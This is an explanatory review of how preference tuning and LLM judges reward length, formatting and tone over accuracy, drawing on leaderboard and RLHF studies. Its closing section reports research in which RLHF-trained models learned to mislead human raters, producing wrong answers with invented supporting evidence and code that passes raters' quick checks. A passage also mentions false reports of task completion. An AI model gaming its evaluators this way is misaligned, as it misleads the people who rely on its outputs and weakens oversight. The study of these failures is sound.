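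The near-perfect figure for style is weaker evidence than it appears because each judge gave its style and overall verdicts in the same reply. One verdict could have influenced the other, or both could reflect a general preference for the stronger model. The instructions defined good style as varied, creative and friendly writing without long lists or formulaic openings. Yet Feuer and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model that ranked above GPT-4 as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, and such answers should have scored poorly under that definition. The style score may therefore have measured general approval rather than style. Testing this would require a separate rater to score style.

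In a second test, the same team made several versions of their top-scoring model's replies, each altered in one respect, and had the judge, GPT-4o mini, score the replies again. For one version, the researchers themselves reversed or changed one important fact in each reply. For the others, GPT-4o mini rewrote the replies under instructions to keep the factual claims unchanged.

| Change to every answer | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
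|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The losses are percentages of the original score, so a model that scored 40 would drop to about 35 with the errors, 15 with the compression and 2 with the sarcasm. A developer training a model against this judge would raise its score far more by removing sarcasm than by correcting factual errors.

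The comparison isn't quite even, because sarcasm and compression affected every sentence while the error affected one. Extreme compression can also remove explanations that a reader needs, even if it keeps the claims. The judge may have missed some errors rather than noticed them and given them little weight. The standard Arena-Hard instructions have the judge write its own answer first, which it can then use to check the responses, but the modified instructions prohibited this. The experiment also had no human judges, and people might weigh these faults differently.

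### The same models before and after DPO

Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines about 152,000 test questions with answer keys from 19 existing sources. They used it to test three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained with SFT on different data, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. "Knowledge" in the table is their world knowledge score, which also covers mathematics, coding and reasoning.

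| Training | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu SFT, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie SFT, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat SFT, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the judge's score every time, but it also lowered the knowledge score by one to two points. The margin of error is half a point for each knowledge score and about 3.5 points for instruction following, so none of the changes in instruction following is distinguishable from zero. Safety improved clearly only in the Magpie model.

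SFT alone could produce just as clear a gap between approval and accuracy. Before any DPO, the Magpie model beat the Tülu model by 14 points on Arena-Hard but trailed it on everything else, including by seven points each on instruction following and safety. Such a gap therefore doesn't prove that a preference stage caused it. Feuer and colleagues found that larger SFT datasets generally raised scores on all three benchmarks with answer keys, but Arena-Hard scores didn't follow the same pattern.

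The loss of knowledge also depended on the method. Starting from the UltraChat SFT model, IPO gave the highest Arena-Hard score of five methods (15.7) and the lowest knowledge score (21.3). ORPO scored 11.5 on Arena-Hard and left knowledge slightly above its starting level, at 23.6, but safety fell by almost five points. The size of the Arena-Hard gains is less certain, because the paper reports a starting score of 9.2 in one comparison and 4.4 in the other.

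### Adjusting votes for style

The organisers of Chatbot Arena tried to remove the influence of style from human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published by the research group that then ran the site, starts from the Bradley-Terry model that reward models also use. Here each language model $m$ has one strength, $\beta_m$, and the chance that A beats B is $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Style control adds a term for how the two answers look:

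$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big).$$

The list $z$ holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The coefficients $\gamma$ measure how strongly each difference predicts a vote. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values and then normalises the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference becomes 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

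In LMSYS's regression of votes on answer style, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If a unit is one standard deviation, as is usual in such regressions, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. That is worth about 43 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so lists owed much of their apparent appeal to the length of the answers that contained them.

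The table gives some models' ranks in August 2024. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, no control | Hard prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
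| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Two small models lost the most, which fits the idea that presentation had made up for weaker content. Formatting mattered more than length for Claude 3 Opus, even though the formatting coefficients were smaller. A model's rating changes by the coefficient multiplied by how far its answers differ from its opponents', so formatting can have a small effect on the average vote but a large effect on the rating of a model that writes in plain text.

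Style control can still be biased by qualities that the regression leaves out. Suppose voters care only about correctness, and longer answers are more often correct because they include worked reasoning. Suppose also that each unit of correctness adds 0.5 to the log odds of winning a vote, and that an answer one standard deviation longer is half a unit more correct. A regression that included length but not correctness would then give length a coefficient of about 0.25, which is what LMSYS found, even though voters didn't care about length. Style control would penalise models for reasoning that made their answers more correct. LMSYS gives chain-of-thought explanations as an example of this problem and proposes randomised trials, because only experiments that change length while holding content fixed can separate the effect of length from that of correctness.

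The adjusted ranks could also be biased in the other direction, because anything that wins votes but isn't on the list, such as warmth or flattery, still counts towards a model's strength. LMSYS did not compare these ranks with results on tests that have answer keys. Claude's rise matched what the organisers called anecdotal experience, but that isn't evidence that the new order is closer to benchmark accuracy.

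### Tone, waiting time and easy questions

In April 2025 the organisers, by then called LMArena, published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the list. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick lost rank under the new controls, while Claude 3.7 gained.

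Those win rates don't isolate the effect of tone. LMArena's example of a negative answer is a grumpy reply to a puzzle in which Sally has three brothers, and each brother has two sisters. The reply puts the number of Sally's sisters at seven, but the correct answer is one. A voter who rejected it might have disliked the tone or noticed the mistake. When the regression included length and formatting, the coefficients for tone were small (0.029 for very positive, −0.043 for negative), while the coefficient for length was still 0.238. Emojis had almost no effect of their own.

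A different group of users showed similar tastes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where users occasionally compare their current model's next reply with one from a hidden model. Answers won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Users also favoured richer formatting and, unexpectedly, answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought.

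Controlling for length, formatting and loading time together moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it replies, and from second to fourth without it. That adjustment is fair if users favored responses because they took longer. But, as with the control for length, if thinking produced better answers and also took longer, the adjustment removes some of the effect of the better answers too.

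Extended thinking helped on the more difficult prompts but made little difference on the others. Difficult prompts were rare, and Scale AI rated most prompts at three or lower on a five-point difficulty scale. Coding made up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning 4.0%. A large gain on a competition mathematics test could therefore leave such a leaderboard almost unchanged, because few of these users asked for that kind of work. Style need not explain every gap between user preference and benchmark accuracy.

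### Choosing a version for the leaderboard

Developers can also train or select a model specifically to win votes. In April 2025, LMArena announced that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its launch announcement, Meta praised Llama 4 Maverick's results on standard benchmarks and, in the same passage, cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), so a casual reader could easily have credited one model with both results.

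The version that Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd on 12 April, after LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautions that score differences between neighbouring models were often marginal, so the gap in ranks exaggerates the gap in votes. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. In response, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, tightened its policy and said that Meta should have been clearer.

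The episode suggests that tuning can make two versions of a model differ considerably in approval. Determining whether the experimental version was also less accurate would require benchmark scores for both.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that private testing was common among a few large companies. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Their main objection was that a company could test many versions and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

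Part of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical entries would on average score about 20 points above its true strength. The paper's simulations also let the versions differ in quality. One passage reports a benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points for 20.

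The rest of the advantage reflects a real preference among voters. Singh and colleagues entered two different candidates for the same release, both of which had done well on internal tests, and the candidates scored 1097 and 1059. By the Elo formula, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes. A company that picks the higher-scoring candidate probably gets a model that Arena's visitors like better, but not necessarily one that knows more.

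Singh and colleagues also tested how useful access to Arena's data is. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with SFT, changing only the share of training data from Arena conversations.

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score stayed within about two points, much as it had when Ivison and colleagues trained on Arena votes. Singh and colleagues regard this as overfitting to the leaderboard. Some of the gain may be overfitting, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. But the model may also have become better at what Arena's visitors ask for, which MMLU doesn't test. Visitors ask about some subjects far more than others, with dozens of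 questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer in one published set of 33,000 conversations. The experiment used one training run per data mixture and an LLM judge, and included no preference training.

Arena disputed much of the paper. In its first reply, which Willison quotes, it stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison objected that this does not address the cherry-picking. The Decoder reports that the organisers also denied that entering several versions gives an automatic advantage, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Both sides have a point. If Arena scores the released model on new votes, the lucky part of its private score should disappear, but the company has still chosen the version that voters liked best,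 and that version will also do well in the new votes.

### How Arena ranks models now

Arena's current rules still permit that kind of selection, though they guard against lucky scores and substituted models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, lets every company test several unreleased versions privately. If a company releases a model it has tested anonymously, the score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the release differs.

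The ratings still come from a Bradley-Terry regression, which Arena extends with style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later changes. In July 2025 Arena improved its method of giving less weight to frequent comparisons, which keeps frequently shown models from dominating the fit. In August 2025 it made the version without style control the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Voters in those chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a regression term for each bias.

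Singh and colleagues raised another problem, which reweighting can't fully solve. Bradley-Terry ratings can compare models A and C through a common opponent B only if the prompts stay much the same. English prompts made up more than 80% in April 2023 and close to half by January 2025, so a model that left the site early was never tested on the later mixture. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the tasks changed was enough to alter the ranking of the others.

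Arena now also measures things other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on how they carry out tasks, using signals such as retries, downloads and signs of user disapproval. In October 2026 it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Neither uses a fixed answer key, so neither can replace benchmarks, but the index counts a false report of success against a model even if a voter would have liked it.

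## Experiments on length and formatting

People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers, but those answers may also have better content. To separate the two effects, researchers have rewarded models for length alone, penalised length during training, and rewritten answers while trying to keep their claims the same. The results suggest that reward models and LLM judges favour padding more than people do, but that all three favour clear structure. Few of these experiments used tests with answer keys, so they provide better evidence about why win rates rise than about what happens to accuracy.

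### Splitting a reward gain by length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues applied PPO to SFT versions of Llama 7B using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which the rejected reply came from a model instructed to be unhelpful. PPO lengthened the answers on all three datasets. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

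The researchers then sorted the answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of SFT and PPO answers within each group. The average gain within groups, weighted by the number of answers, is the part of the improvement that length can't explain. If training only made long answers more common, the overall reward could rise while this average stayed at zero. It accounted for 2% of the overall gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

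The 2% figure is uncertain because the WebGPT answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length, so there were few of similar length to compare. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers much shorter, the non-length share was 15%. A small non-length share also doesn't mean that the content stayed the same, since adding a correct step makes an answer longer.

### Length as the only reward

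Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens in the answer:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly that length earned a reward of 1, and an answer half that length earned 0.5. A simpler baseline was the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model. A simulated panel of annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared 500 answers from each method with those of the SFT model.

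| Method | WebGPT: tokens | WebGPT: win rate | Stack: tokens | Stack: win rate | RLCD: tokens | RLCD: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 230 | 58% | 257 | 58% | 94 | 63% |
| PPO with length reward | 118 | 56% | 252 | 59% | 98 | 64% |
| Same, without KL penalty | 167 | 53% | 248 | 58% | 163 | 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 | 48% | 249 | 57% | 117 | 52% |

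The length reward came within two points of the learned reward on every dataset, a gap no larger than the sampling error. A win over the SFT model is therefore weak evidence that training with a reward model improved quality beyond the effect of length.

But length alone doesn't determine the win rate. On WebGPT and RLCD, the length-trained models beat the longest of eight answers while writing less, so training had changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the models write more descriptively to reach the target length. The formula also penalises answers that overshoot the target, whereas choosing the longest of eight may select rambling ones. The study doesn't establish which of these matters, and the researchers warn that their simulated annotators may favour longer answers.

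The reward models had greatly amplified a mild preference for longer answers in the data. WebGPT's labelers chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores for eight answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. When pairs were removed so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

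Balancing the data worked much better on Stack. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the language model trained with it beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 203. Votes on technical answers evidently contained useful information besides length, which the standard reward model had used poorly.

The exaggeration also occurs in larger models and with human labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used human-labelled preferences to train Llama 3.3 70B with reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on data that favoured longer English answers led the language model to write answers well beyond the lengths in that data.

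### Comparing models as if their answers were equally long

AlpacaEval 2 was easy to manipulate through length. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told a GPT-4 Turbo model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

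$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of the model and the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Because $\tanh$ levels off, a length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two counts as only 0.96. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win rates over all 805 instructions.

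The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to between 41.9% and 51.6% and reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places as its score dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the idea that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

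Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence that this was a real improvement is moderate (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so the closer match suggests only that the GPT-4 judge favoured them more strongly than people did.

The method treats any advantage from length as unwanted, so it can also penalise useful explanations, as Arena's style control can. Even after the correction, the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo scored eight points below the normal one, perhaps because it left out something useful.

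The correction also made a new kind of cheating possible. A developer could cut off every answer except the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's, and the regression would attribute the poor results to shortness. In a test with GPT-4 answers, this trick raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ small, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and hardly affected entries that had not been manipulated.

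### Penalising length during DPO

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length during training instead. It subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the DPO loss, this adds $\alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$ to the expression inside $\sigma$, so training gives more weight to pairs in which people chose the shorter answer. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight falls to 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

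Park and colleagues tested a length penalty for DPO on Pythia 2.8B, using Anthropic's conversations and a set of Reddit summaries. The preferred replies in Anthropic's data averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The penalty removed most of the extra length without significantly changing the win rate, as judged by GPT-4.

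Models with the length penalty and a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$). At this length, the length-penalized models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. They had also moved further from their starting point, so the length penalty doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, the results show that preference tuning can increase approval without making answers much longer, although the WebGPT experiment might have suggested otherwise.

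The paper attributes the extra length to the same problem that Gao and colleagues found in reward models, which is that the answers are unlike the training data. DPO's implicit reward had little relation to length on the training pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the trained model wrote. Some of this may arise because the implicit reward adds up a log probability ratio for every token. On text the trained model writes, the expected log ratio at each token can't be negative, so longer answers tend to have higher totals even if the model has learned no preference for length.

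Neither of those DPO tasks has an answer key. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) provides more direct evidence about accuracy. Its version of DPO produced answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance, especially in reasoning, which suggests that ordinary DPO's bias toward longer answers had somewhat reduced their quality.

### Bold text, lists, links and emojis

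Formatting is easier than length to change without affecting content, because a program can delete bold markers and leave every word in place. For each of several features, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took 200 answers that had the feature and made a copy of each without it. They measured how often judges preferred the original, counting ties as half a win. If a judge ignored the feature, the original's win rate would be about 50%.

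| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork critic | ArmoRM reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 88.8% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 97.3% | 55.0% |
| Links | 87.3% | 75.0% | 27.0% |

ArmoRM scores several qualities separately, which may explain why it was neutral about lists and emojis. It still strongly favoured bold text.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence on human preferences came only from ordinary votes between answers that also differed in content. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones contained bold text, while 38.8% and 31.7% contained lists. The paper concludes that people share GPT-4's preference for bold text and lists but not for emojis and links. Its figures support a weaker claim, since preferred answers contained emojis (0.73% against 0.62%) and links (1.20% against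 1.08%) slightly more often. Length probably matters more than any of these features. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, found that controlling for markdown formatting changed its evaluation results less than controlling for length did.

A few hundred examples were enough to give a reward model a strong bias toward bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with either format from a version of UltraFeedback, trained a reward model on the rest, and then added pairs in which the formatted copy was preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88% and the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. For lists, 0.14% was enough to reach 71.5%. The researchers made the test pairs in the same way as the added ones, so the bias may be stronger on this test than it would be on other pairs.

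However, the bias carried over to language models. DPO with the biased reward models increased the use of bold text and lists, and PPO increased it further because it keeps scoring new answers that the model generates during training. Even the reward model trained without formatted examples led Llama 3 8B to use more bold text and lists.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. In one run, the preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, while accuracy on the reasoning pairs in RewardBench rose from 85.1% to 88.6%. In a separate run, the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, and accuracy on the same pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.4%. Evidently, these reward models could identify better reasoning without a strong preference for formatting.

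### Rewriting answers for human judges

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked people to compare rewritten answers. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, for example by making it longer without changing anything else, and then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. People compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that side effects of rewriting would not count as effects of the feature. For length and structure, the questions came from Chatbot Arena, and three paid raters judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

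Raters preferred the longer version in 33.7% of the pairs where a majority agreed, while four reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time on average. The gap was similar for jargon, with people preferring the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time and reward models 47.5%. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often.

These results separate the effects of length and structure, which are mixed together in the vote data. People reading the same pair mostly choose the shorter version, so a reward model that favours padding predicts their choices wrongly, while one that favours structure predicts them well. LLM judges were also biased towards agreeing with the user, choosing the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

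The rewrites did not keep the claims exactly the same. In the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress. The longer one recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, in much stiffer prose. Raters may have disliked the prose more than the length. The structure result may also be unreliable, because the instruction that the paper prints for removing structure is actually the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the less structured version may not have been what the researchers intended.

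### When a longer answer has room for more

People who dislike padding may still like longer answers that contain more. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with practising lawyers. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the higher-quality document was also the longer one, so the lawyers' choices couldn't show whether they were responding to quality or length.

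The team therefore had the model rewrite the weaker document at greater length. If the better document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the team asked for about 2,000 words to reverse the gap. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs made 300 new judgments. The share of judgments favoring the document labelled "excellent" fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple calculation divides the original advantage into a part due to length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$. It assumes that the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else:

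$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437.$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues caution that this is not an estimate of bias, because the model was free to add useful analysis when it wrote more. In their original comparisons, the better document won 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, which also counts against the idea that the lawyers simply rewarded length.

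Together with the rewriting experiment, these results suggest that people want more content rather than more words. But the two studies used different readers, tasks and writing models, so confirming this would require giving the same readers padded and enriched versions of one answer. Extra content also isn't necessarily correct or important. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that preferred answers were systematically longer, but that preference was negatively associated with ratings of safety-critical qualities.

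Votes alone, even in large numbers, can't show whether formatting swayed voters or helped them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French comparison site Compar:IA, found a correlation of −0.98 between the change in a model's rating after style control and how much formatting the model used. That correlation describes only what the adjustment did, and the study, like LMSYS, calls for an experiment to answer the question.

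### Style as part of the value

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the RLHF Book, Lambert objects to treating style as a contaminant. He points out that retelling a familiar story can produce a new bestseller, and that style is closely tied to the information it conveys. If RLHF makes a model more enjoyable to use, he argues, that is valuable whatever the benchmarks show. He also notes that style needn't mean length, since many people attribute the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 assistants to answers more succinct and clever than their rivals'.

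Lambert illustrates the effect of preference tuning by comparing how two versions of Tülu 3 70B explain RLHF. The SFT version writes four plain paragraphs. The DPO version is longer and uses numbered points and bold headings. Lambert chose the example to show a change in style and describes the information as similar, but some of the content also improved. The DPO answer explains that the system infers a reward function from comparisons between pairs, which is the central idea of the method and is missing from the SFT answer.

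In the rewriting experiment, people chose clearer organisation when the claims were meant to be the same. This supports Lambert's view that a higher win rate can reflect a real benefit to readers even when benchmark accuracy doesn't change.

Lambert accepts that developers can take this too far. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, he traces much of open models' chattiness to their training data. GPT-4 chose many of the winning answers in that data, and these often came from OpenAI's models or resembled their style, so training made that style more likely. He also cites the team behind Alibaba's first Qwen models, who reported in 2023 that DPO had improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 chose a version of their model with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over the versions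 that LLM judges rated highest in chat.

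## Human approval checked against known answers

Raters often approve wrong answers, and a reward based on their judgments can teach a model to write wrong answers that are harder to catch. Researchers can measure this by asking people to judge the model's outputs from before and after training, using questions with known answers. In the best-known experiment, RLHF raised approval and left accuracy almost unchanged. A later critique found that, in the question-answering half of the experiment, neither the model nor its reward model received enough of the text to tell right answers from wrong ones.

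### Two tasks with answer keys

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested one model on reading and another on programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a benchmark whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept each question's correct option and its most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

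Wen and colleagues used PPO to train two models after SFT, Llama 2 7B for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programming task. They used three rewards. Two came from reward models for the reading task, one trained on about 38,700 Arena votes and the other on about 8,500 human judgments of answers and arguments on the same kind of question. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a third reward model, so they imitated raters with a rule. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. The rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's.

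The raters had some relevant skill and earned more money for correct judgments. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about a passage. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. No rater knew which version of a model had produced an output. An output counted as approved if the rater was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

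| Reward | Change in approval | Rater error, before | Rater error, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed under any of the three rewards. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than chance. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise.

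The table also shows where the extra approval went. Let $a$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $R$ the share that are correct and approved, and $W$ the share that are wrong and approved. Approval is then $R + W$, and the raters' error rate is $(a - R) + W$. If $a$ stays the same,

$$\Delta W = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error}), \qquad \Delta R = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{error}).$$

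Almost all the additional approval went to wrong outputs. Under the Arena reward, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved rose by 8.4 points, while the share that were correct and approved rose by 1.0. Under the task-specific reward, the wrong but approved share rose by 10.8 points and the correct and approved share fell by 4.8. In programming, the first rose by 14.4 points and the second barely changed.

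The study used 250 outputs from each version of a model, so a difference in approval has a sampling error of four or five points, and the six-point rise could be chance. The increases in false approval are less likely to be chance. They were between 18 and 24 points, with a sampling error of about seven points based on about 100 outputs per version. Error rates also rose for most individual raters (71%, 76% and 90% of them in the three experiments), so a few gullible raters are unlikely to have caused the increases.

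The raters' comments suggest how the outputs had changed. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes drifted from one option to the other or used invented, irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments consistently supported its choice, and the evidence it invented was more relevant and included statistics. After RLHF, the programming model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One program written after RLHF passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

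### When correctness is the reward

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with correctness itself as the reward, a form of RLVR. Accuracy rose on both tasks, but human approval, measured on 160 questions, rose only slightly or fell. False approval increased much less than under the imperfect rewards.

In the reading task, this reward depended only on the chosen option, so it did not train the model to argue well. Raters found many of its arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which counted as disapproval. In programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated. A developer who relied on these raters would probably have chosen a model trained on an imperfect reward over the more accurate one.

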